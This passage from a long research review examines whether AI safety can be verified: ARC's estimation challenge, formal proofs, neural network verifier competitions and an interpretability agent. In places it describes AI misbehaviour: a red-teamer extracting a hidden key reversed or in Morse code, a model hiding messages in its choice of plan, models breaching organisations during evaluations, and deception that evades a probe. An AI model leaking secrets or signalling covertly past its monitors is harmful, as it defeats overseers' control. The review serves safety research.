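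In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that compute the largest number so far and others that compute the largest with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But it has explained only five of the original network's 16 neurons, and the small errors in its approximations grow as it moves on to more complex neurons. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

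A commenter on Paul Christiano's announcement that he was returning to lead ARC claims to have done better by calculating the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the reported accuracy matches a sampling estimate to six decimal places, with a stated difference of zero. Sampling estimates have random error, so such a close match suggests that both numbers came from the same samples.

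### A contest that sampling has been winning

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm for random networks, with prizes for the most accurate estimates from a fixed amount of computation. Contestants could use any method, but ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

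In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. A win for ARC's approach in Phase 2 would be less impressive than a win in the first phase, because ARC's theory predicts an advantage in wide, shallow networks.

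*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, helps explain what went wrong. One team found that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated averages passed from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulated. More encouragingly, the same team cut a sampler's variance by a factor of 2.39 on new networks by correcting it with a calculated average from layer 6. The survey is unreviewed, and its author compiled it with a language model's help. These figures may not represent the best entries, because the top contestants had published nothing about their methods.

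The matching sampling principle is only that a good enough mechanistic algorithm exists, so the first phase doesn't refute it. The principle seems hard to refute at all, because ARC can always reply to a failed heuristic estimate that the estimator lacked the right explanation, and because ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic".

### When the estimator misses something

An estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of the error. ARC could check its results on random networks because it could draw 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion). Nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for a frontier model by sampling. A guarantee that holds on average over networks also provides little assurance about one particular network, especially if training has favoured weights that look safe.

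The hardest case is a backdoor an attacker has hidden cryptographically. Most cryptographers believe any program can be disguised so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's researcher concedes that a network disguised this way would defeat mechanistic analysis, and proposes recording new structure as training creates it. A developer might be able to do that, but an outside auditor with only the finished weights could not.

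Another difficulty is that ARC's algorithms start from a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for what people will ask a chatbot. The same account argues that sampling inputs is acceptable, because nothing has optimised users' questions to fool anyone, while training may have optimised the model to look good. This is reasonable for homework questions, but attackers do optimise their prompts to fool the model.

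Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every trained network has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. He values the work as a backup because he thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

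## Can the safety property be written down?

Proofs, solver certificates and estimates of rare failures all depend on an exact statement of what counts as a failure. The shop can write such a statement for its access key, but some supporters of proof hope to rule out much larger harms. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that DNA-synthesis machines and drones should not operate without a proof of safety. They add that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably never do. Critics doubt that anyone can state such properties precisely, or model the world well enough to prove them.

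### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. A proof about a drone is about a mathematical model of the drone, and it carries over to the real one only if the model is accurate. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but this established nothing about the physical landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

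Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating the whole body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state.

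Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't cause harm, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Dickson takes this as a sign that nobody can produce one. The argument gets somewhat weaker as AI makes proofs easier to produce, but he expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling the world, which is the harder part.

An older version of the objection concerned physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. But they acknowledge, as Dickson does, that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

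### Three properties of a DNA sequence

Much of the disagreement about DNA comes from people having different properties in mind. The most demanding property is that a sequence is safe for humans. Tegmark and Omohundro would require this of any AI that designs biochemicals. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting this requirement would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he thinks its supporters claim too much for it.

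Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and a synthesis machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. This property is easy to state because it involves no biology. For the same reason, a proof of it would not establish whether the board was right to approve a sequence, or what someone could assemble from several approved fragments.

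*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by ARIA's Nora Ammann, proposes a property between these two. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, researchers would model every pairing of a protein it codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane rather than a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. She says the wider screening system she would build on this check is too hard for current methods.

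Her property also doesn't cover every harmful sequence. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of human cells, so a check that modelled only proteins could miss them. A sequence can also do harm without entering a human cell, for example by coding for a toxin that bacteria then produce.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally to guaranteed safe AI. Once someone has a world model and a specification, they still have to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. He thinks the approach therefore moves the problem without solving it, and he would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

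Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption that wind speeds stay below a certain limit, but can't find that assumption by inspecting a billion weights. However, not every approach needs the same assumptions. A company that tests a car on public roads doesn't have to model other drivers, because real ones are there. It only has to assume that they will keep driving in much the same way.

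Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the defender needs a model that covers every plan an attacker might try, which is more than the attacker needs to carry out one of them.

### Conservative models

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. She calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't.

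Suppose a drone's controller corrects its course once a second, and the wind can push the drone at most 5 metres between corrections. The model allows any push of up to 5 metres in any direction, so it doesn't need to predict the wind. If the controller makes sure the drone is more than 5 metres from every building at the start of each second, the drone can't be blown into one. A gust that pushes it 8 metres would break the assumption. Raising the limit to 50 metres would cover storms, but the drone could then never fly down an ordinary street.

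In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful. This is too harsh for physical quantities with known limits, since engineers already prove that some robots avoid collisions under stated assumptions. The objection is more convincing for models of people. Another commenter asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. The obvious safe assumption is that any message could lead a reader to believe or do anything, but no chatbot would count as safe under that assumption.

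Dickson also sees little value in guarantees that fall well short of certainty, because even a 1% chance that a machine makes a dangerous pathogen is too high. Ammann calls the choice between complete confidence and mere estimates a "false dichotomy". An early version of ARIA's programme thesis even accepted some estimates guaranteed to be correct only as computation approaches infinity. A proven bound of one in a billion would be worth having, but it is only as reliable as the model behind it, so allowing for probabilities doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

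### Narrow systems, narrow specifications

Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed systems to show that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of near-future AI in general to show that it is important. He accepts that different people often make the two arguments. Still, Tegmark and Omohundro's AGI that provably never lies is far beyond anything Ammann defends.

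A narrow specification can still be useful for a system that contains an AI nobody understands. In one design that Ammann describes, a simple backup controller can take over from the AI flying a drone. Before each move, the system checks that the backup could still bring the drone to safety after it. Engineers have to specify only which situations the backup can recover from, not what counts as flying well. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that people can specify that a car must not hit anyone, even if they can't define what it would mean for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

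Specifications can also limit what an untrusted AI communicates. If an AI can choose among 1,024 equally good delivery plans, it could hide a 10-bit message in its choice. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee depends on assumptions, which a monitor can check. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and a proof of containment that assumed a correct configuration would not have covered those runs. Monitoring helps only if the false assumption shows up in time and the system has a safe state to return to, as a drone does if it can land. There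 is no such state after a key has leaked, because the leak cannot be undone.

### Which properties can be stated?

Whether people can state a property exactly is separate from how much of the harm it covers. The table lists five properties, with the hardest to state last.

| Property | Exact statement | What a proof would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety of code | The program never reads or writes memory outside what it has reserved | Whether the program does the right thing, and whether the hardware works |
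| Numerical output range | For every input in D, the output lies between a and b | Whether a value within the range is the right one |
| Agreement between circuit and model | For every input in D, their outputs differ by at most δ | Whether the behaviour they share is safe |
| No forbidden token on a finite domain | For every prompt in D, the reply doesn't contain token t | The same harm in other words, and every prompt outside D |
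| Does not deceive | None that people agree on | Whatever separates the formal substitute from deception |

A proof might establish that an insulin pump never delivers more than 5 units at a time, but 5 units could still be too many for a particular patient. A circuit that matches its model could still leak a secret key if the model does. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A launch system could provably require the correct code and still offer almost no protection if the code is that easy to guess.

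Deception is difficult to define formally in a different way. To deceive people is, roughly, to try to make them believe something you believe is false, so a formal statement would have to define what the model believes, what it is trying to do and what counts as misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and forbidding only advice the model believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases, so there may be no single definition.

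Developers could instead prove a substitute property. One candidate is that no reply contradicts a fixed list of facts. But a model could violate this through an honest mistake, or satisfy it while misleading people with true statements. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph presented out of context. Another candidate is that a deception probe's score stays below a threshold on every prompt in D. This property is exact, but proving it would not rule out deception that the probe misses.

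Substitutes also become less reliable once someone optimises for them, a problem Dalrymple and colleagues discuss as Goodhart's law. If a developer trains a model until it satisfies the probe specification, the proof would succeed whether the model has learned to be honest or to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect.

### From a leak to a specification

In the plan Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, people write the specification and AI produces both the code and the proof. People therefore have to know what to forbid. In an online discussion of provably safe AI, one supporter concedes that working out the rules is "not at all trivial" and thinks it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade. Exploration can help, because people can generalise from failures they have already seen.

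Suppose a red-teamer asks the shop's assistant, in Welsh, to recite its access key backwards, and it does. The shop's original rule, that no reply may contain the key, misses this leak. The shop could forbid the reversed key as well, but the next red-teamer might get the key in Morse code, or one character per message. These leaks have something in common, which is that the reply would have been different if the key had been different. The shop can forbid that directly. Let k be the key in the assistant's hidden instructions, x everything else it reads (the customer's messages and the results of any database searches), and M(x, k) its reply. If K is the set of possible keys, the new specification is

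$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall k, k' \in K:\ M(x,k) = M(x,k')$$

If customers would see the same replies whichever key the shop used, they can't learn anything about the key from those replies. Computer scientists call this noninterference. It is a hyperproperty, a property that can only be checked by comparing several runs of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that specifications can include hyperproperties, while the reward functions used in training usually can't express them.

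The assistant would probably violate this specification, since changing any part of a prompt can change a word somewhere in the reply. The shop can fix this, as the specification suggests, by taking the key out of the hidden instructions and having ordinary software add it to each database request. The model then never receives the key, so the property holds whatever the model's weights are.

The specification still allows a harmful reply. Suppose a customer types in someone else's order number and the assistant replies with that person's home address. The assistant would give the same reply with any key, so it satisfies the specification. Someone has to find or foresee this failure before the shop can require that replies include details of only the customer's own orders.

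A similar rule, that feedback must not depend on which employer a user names, would cover the AuditBench model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but not a model that recognised them by their writing style.

AI could speed up the process. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications and to generate cases that satisfy one candidate specification but violate another. The reversed key, for example, satisfies the shop's original rule but violates noninterference.

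### What would settle the question

The two sides have nearly agreed on a test of their disagreement about modelling the physical world. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 list of projects by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, includes building a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to build the lock or it would have failed in design, in manufacture or by being picked. A supporter replied that he would like to take the bet.

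A lock that survived skilled lockpickers would show that a model of a small physical object can be accurate enough to support a proof against one kind of attack. Failure would count heavily against proofs about DNA, because a lock is far simpler than a cell. Hatfield-Dodds also sets a harder exercise, writing a world model and specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous work while allowing legitimate research by a biologist such as Kevin Esvelt.

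So far there is little evidence of either kind. A supporter commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that there are "not yet compelling demonstrations". ARIA's revised thesis still lists how to formally model more types of systems as a research question. Progress could be slow, judging by cryptography. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list who used to work in that field recalls that it took researchers decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than those AI safety needs.

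For narrow AI systems, a more direct test would be to publish the specification, then pay independent red-teamers to find harmful behaviour that satisfies it. If they kept finding serious cases after several rounds of revision, the result would support Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds's view of that kind of system, while a decline to rare and minor cases would support the defenders' view.

A definition of deception would have to pass a harder version of this test. It would have to match people's judgements about conversations that weren't used to write it, and still match them after developers had trained a model to satisfy it.

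## Can proofs reach the models in use?

Some properties are easier to define than deception, such as a limit on the numbers a network outputs, but existing verifiers are far from able to prove them about a network as large as the shop's language model. Verification is hard in general, and language models also contain operations that are especially difficult to bound.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

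A small network can encode a hard logic puzzle. In a 3-SAT puzzle, someone has a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. To turn this into a network, let each letter be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and give each clause one neuron. The neuron for the example is

$$\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

It outputs 1 when B is true and A and C are false, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other combinations. Two more neurons per letter handle values between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If y is the sum of all these terms, y is 0 only when the input solves the puzzle. So the claim that y > 0 for every input is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

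Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying claims like these about ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier that could quickly settle every such claim could also quickly solve every problem in a large class that includes 3-SAT, and every known algorithm for those problems takes impractically long on the worst cases. The difficulty comes from the number of on-off combinations, which for 300 neurons can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

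A true claim may have no short proof, even though a single short counterexample is always enough to refute a false one. Most computer scientists believe that for some kinds of puzzle, the shortest proof that a puzzle has no solution becomes enormous as the puzzles grow, so a cleverer verifier wouldn't help.

### What the worst case implies

If the usual beliefs about NP-complete problems are right, these results rule out a verifier that is fast on every network. They don't establish that any particular trained network is hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT networks, some with up to 100 letters, in about 100 seconds or less per network. When researchers first verified the 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks,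 checking some properties took days and other checks never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

Verifiers can do this because many neurons are stable, meaning that they stay on or stay off throughout the domain, and stable neurons don't need to be split. But stability depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can therefore make a network easier to verify, but someone who wants to hide a fault could make it harder to verify.

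Certifying a circuit takes many verifier calls, and any of them may be a hard case. Hadad and colleagues compare how many calls different searches need. The search that needs the fewest, from earlier work by Adolfi and colleagues, removes components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where the circuit stops being faithful. For a network with a million components, this takes about 20 calls, but it guarantees only that one component of the circuit is essential. A single pass that tries removing each component in turn takes a million calls, and repeating the pass until every remaining component is individually essential can take up to a trillion. Certification already took up to 90 minutes per circuit on networks with at most 72 components.

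### Why attention is harder to bound

A verifier can split the analysis of a ReLU network into cases by fixing which neurons are on, and the network is linear in each case. Attention stays nonlinear however many cases the verifier considers, because each attention score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The scores then go through softmax, a nonlinear function that converts them into weights adding up to 1.

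Suppose an attention head reads two tokens, each carrying the value 10. Its attention weights add up to 1, so it always outputs exactly 10. If each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights separately, so it allows both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, and the resulting bounds on the output are 2.4 and 17.6.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the average of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the verifier has to divide one uncertain number by another. If there are only two activations, one between 1 and 2 and the other between −1 and 0, the first always normalises to exactly 1. But the numerator and denominator each range from 0.5 to 1.5, so a verifier that ignores the connection between them gets a range from 1/3 to 3. Better methods track some of these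 connections, but the remaining slack compounds from layer to layer, as in the earlier example with random weights.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such methods to a real language model, GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). It certifies bounds on attention in the first two layers. The straightforward calculation would have needed about 590,000 terms for each attention score, so the paper uses a shortcut that takes about a second per sample. CROWN gave tighter bounds than interval arithmetic on small models but looser ones on GPT-2. The GPT-2 certificates cover small regions around five sample inputs, and they limit attention in those two layers but not the model's output.

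### The 2026 competition

In the competition, each verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either report that the property holds or give a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 such problems in 24 groups. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them (94%), reporting 1,982 properties as proved and giving 1,182 counterexamples. The table lists some of the groups.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
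|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays right when every pixel changes slightly | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
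| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays right when pixels change slightly | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays right when chosen pixels change slightly | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Other groups tested whether outputs stay within a range, whether a larger input always gives a larger output, and whether a controller keeps a drone stable.

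The 94% overstates what verifiers can do, because nearly a third of the problems use the tiny sentence classifiers. The competitors also vote on which groups of problems enter the main track. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its problems are. The winner solved every VGG-16 problem but only 61.5% of those for transformers less than a thousandth as large. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while the people who proposed the transformer problems removed the images that a simple method could verify.

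Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in AuditBench, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about a million times as many as the vision transformers. It also runs once for every token it writes, so verifying a property of a whole reply involves hundreds of passes through the network. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the competition's networks grew every year from 2020 to 2022, but VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, comes from a 2022 benchmark. Since 2022, verifiers have become much better at problems of a given size, but the competition offers little evidence that they are getting closer to handling deployed language models.

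Of these problems, the sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. They decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts the sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The verifier found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, although some of them may not correspond to any sentence.

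The competition also gives full credit for proofs that nobody has checked. A verifier called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. This may be right, but the rules count such an answer as wrong only if another verifier finds a counterexample. The proposers had already removed images for which an attack could find one. ACT had ten results marked incorrect on other groups. Another entry, SobolBox, got credit for 204 reported proofs, although its author acknowledges that they rely on sampling and are unsound. Ladner and colleagues would like verifiers eventually to produce a certificate for every proof they report.

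### Training networks to be easier to verify

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built, so developers can train it to be easier to verify. One method penalises loose bounds in the training objective. The competition report gives results for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs for which α,β-CROWN proved that no pixel change up to the stated size alters the classifier's correct answer.

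| Network | Largest pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these photographs right, so networks with this guarantee are much less accurate, especially when it covers larger changes. The verifier's limits can also affect the choice of network. In the first two rows, the timeouts mean that the wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%. The wide network may well be more robust, but a developer who needs a certificate would choose the standard one because its proven accuracy is higher.

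The competition's vision transformers involve similar sacrifices. They have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, which makes it easy to bound. The models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

Simpler attention could weaken a language model even more. Developers can impose a Lipschitz limit, which caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this prevents attention from concentrating sharply on one token, as many algorithms require. Suppose the shop's assistant must copy an order number from a conversation of 10,000 tokens. If the limit lets the right token's score exceed the others by at most 5, that token gets at most 1.5% of the attention. A 99% share would require a lead of about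 14.

Gao's weight-sparse transformers set most weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to bound. Somani's solver could handle small circuits based on these models, but bounding a whole model's output is a much larger task. Gao's team found that making the weights sparser reduces capability. Ladner and Althoff cite the team's work in saying that methods for tracing circuits in the model itself don't yet scale to frontier language models.

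Even if these methods improve, certifying a specially trained network will not establish how an ordinary deployed model behaves, or whether the certified network does anything harmful outside its specified domain.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can already do much of the work of building verifiers and writing proofs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 main-track problems with no result marked incorrect. This is strong test evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but nobody has proved that it is.

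Lean uses a small program to check every step of a proof. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write Lean versions of the proofs in their study of replacement networks. On the 2025 benchmark of verified programming, models had their lowest success rate, 27%, in Lean, but they have improved since.

But a verification method can be proved sound and still not give useful bounds. Ladner and Althoff's Lean proofs support the mathematics behind their method, yet the bounds they got from it were still large. An AI might invent tighter methods, or find a compact argument that people have missed. However, the complexity results suggest that some true properties of networks have no short proof to find.

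A machine-checked proof also establishes only the theorem as written. If an AI writes both the theorem and the proof, someone has to check that it hasn't proved something easier than intended, such as a property of a simplified model with its normalisation removed.

### Proofs about the software instead

Ordinary programs are much easier to verify than neural networks because programmers divide them into functions with separate purposes. Each function can have a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. A verifier can then check each function against its own contract, assuming that the functions it calls meet theirs. The weights of a language model have no such divisions.

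In *ConVer* (2026), language models write the contracts and loop invariants, and a conventional checker tests them. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on seven of 11 programs with recursion or difficult loops. The other four needed complicated invariants that span several functions. The checker alone succeeded on 42% of 24 harder programs, and adding contracts written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B raised this to 62%. More capable models did better, and these models are fairly small, so frontier models would probably do better still.

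A proof about code does not show how the model that wrote the code will behave in conversation, or what it will write when nobody requires a proof.

The shop can also verify the software around its assistant. It has already taken the access key out of the prompt, and it could next prove that the database program returns an order's details only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The assistant could then no longer reveal another customer's address from the database, regardless of its weights or the language the customer writes in. This result is far stronger than any that a verifier can currently get from the weights of a large language model, and it requires a proof about a short program.

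Such a proof covers what information reaches the model and what actions it can take, but not the content of its replies. The assistant could still give a made-up delivery date or dangerous advice about a product. If the shop lets it issue refunds, the software can provably cap each one at £50, but the model still decides who gets one. An agent that edits code or manages servers needs much broader permissions to be useful, so even with limits on its surroundings, more of the risk depends on the model's behaviour.

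Another kind of proof would let a company show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a reply. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs for this and projects that checking one would take about six minutes for a 12-layer model as wide as GPT-2, or 30 seconds with 12 processor threads. If researchers ever certify a language model, customers could use such a proof to confirm that the company is running the certified version. The proof would not show that the reply is safe, since it would be just as valid for a reply that gives away the access key.

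## Can discovery and verification be kept apart?

Researchers trying to prove a claim about a network usually change the claim several times, using what they learn from each failure, so in practice discovery and verification happen together. It may still be possible to separate the evidence afterwards, if people can tell which results tested the final claim and which only helped to write it.

### How a failed proof improves a hypothesis

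The two-neuron network from earlier has output y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a researcher doesn't yet know what it computes. She tries the inputs (1, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6), gets 1, 0.5 and 0, and guesses that y = x₁ − x₂.

She then has a solver search for an input where the guess is wrong. It returns (0, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the guess gives −1. She notices that x₁ was never smaller than x₂ in her examples, so she revises the guess to "the larger input minus the smaller" and runs the solver again. It finds no counterexample, either where x₁ ≥ x₂ or where x₁ < x₂, which proves the new guess for every input.

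This is a counterexample-guided loop. The researcher ran the same program both times, but the solver's first answer was a discovery and its second was a verification. The loop works less well when a verifier returns "unknown", because the researcher has no counterexample to learn from. Wu and colleagues had to examine the networks on which their proofs failed before they found the gap in their explanation.

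The final proof is just as strong no matter how many guesses the solver refutes along the way. A statistical test would be weaker after many attempts, as with the 100 coin-flip features.

### Choices made after looking

The researcher could instead have responded to the counterexample by keeping her first guess, y = x₁ − x₂, and restricting the domain to inputs where x₁ ≥ x₂. The solver would have proved that too. The theorem would be true, but it would cover only half the inputs, and she would have chosen that half because her guess worked there.

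Real studies involve similar choices. Somani's largest proof covers the same 1,280 prompts he used to select and calibrate the circuit, and Ladner and Althoff build their domains from sampled activations. The proofs are still valid, but a reader who doesn't know about these choices may think they cover more than they do.

Researchers also choose the tolerance. Suppose they want to certify that a circuit's output scores stay within δ of the model's. The verifier fails at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 but succeeds at 0.5, so they report 0.5. Whether 0.5 is tight enough depends on how far the model's highest-scoring token leads the second-highest. If the lead is always at least 1.2, errors of 0.5 in both scores can reduce it by at most 1.0, so the circuit always picks the same token as the model. If the lead is sometimes 0.3, the circuit may pick a different one. The researchers could have worked out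 the tolerance they needed before running the verifier, since anything below half the smallest lead is enough.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof can also fail to establish what its authors meant because they wrote the statement down wrongly. Suppose the shop wants to prove that its database program never gives a customer's address to anyone else. An engineer writes, for every request r,

$$\text{user}(r) \ne \text{owner}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reply to } r \text{ contains no address}$$

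But in the formal model of a request, the engineer set the order's owner to the name of the logged-in user, because the two matched in every example. The condition on the left is then never true, so the statement holds for any program, including one that prints every address in the database, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

The shop can look for such mistakes with ordinary tests. It can have a solver search for a request that satisfies the condition, and if none exists, the theorem guarantees nothing. It can also break the program on purpose, for example by making it print an address in every reply, and see whether the proof still succeeds. This second test can reveal subtler errors, such as a specification that covers the billing address but forgets the delivery address. But it reveals only errors related to the faults someone thought to plant, so the shop still needs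 open-ended search to find out whether it has proved the right thing.

### An agent that guesses and tests

AI agents can now go through the whole cycle of guessing, testing and revising. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes one called HYVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain"). People give HYVE a circuit they have already located, and it has to work out what each component does.

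HYVE first writes and runs code to observe a component, then proposes a hypothesis about its role. It writes a validation plan specifying which activations to change, what the hypothesis predicts, and which results would support or refute it. It then runs the planned test and decides whether the hypothesis passed. If not, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

In one case, the circuit computed the running fraction of tokens that were the letter x. HYVE found that a component's output was stronger for some tokens than others, and hypothesized that the component detects x. It tested this by swapping the component's activations between x and other tokens, in both directions. The circuit's outputs changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped, which supported the hypothesis.

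Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small circuits with 163 components. Researchers had built the circuits from short programs, so they knew the right answers. The table shows the results with four language models running the agent. People rated how sound the plans were for a sample of 17 components.

| Model running HYVE | Component roles correct | Overall task correct | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without error |
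|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

There were only five possible roles, and an agent that always gave the most common one would have scored 44%. The first three models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half its code failed to run. In other cases the code ran but the plan was weak. For a circuit that flags spam keywords, HYVE guessed that a component combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the component at the spam words and ablate one neuron, which could damage the answer whether or not the component uses earlier tokens.

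Because the agent can revise its hypothesis, it also has up to three chances to pass a weak test with a wrong one. If all three hypotheses fail, HYVE keeps the last as a tentative explanation.

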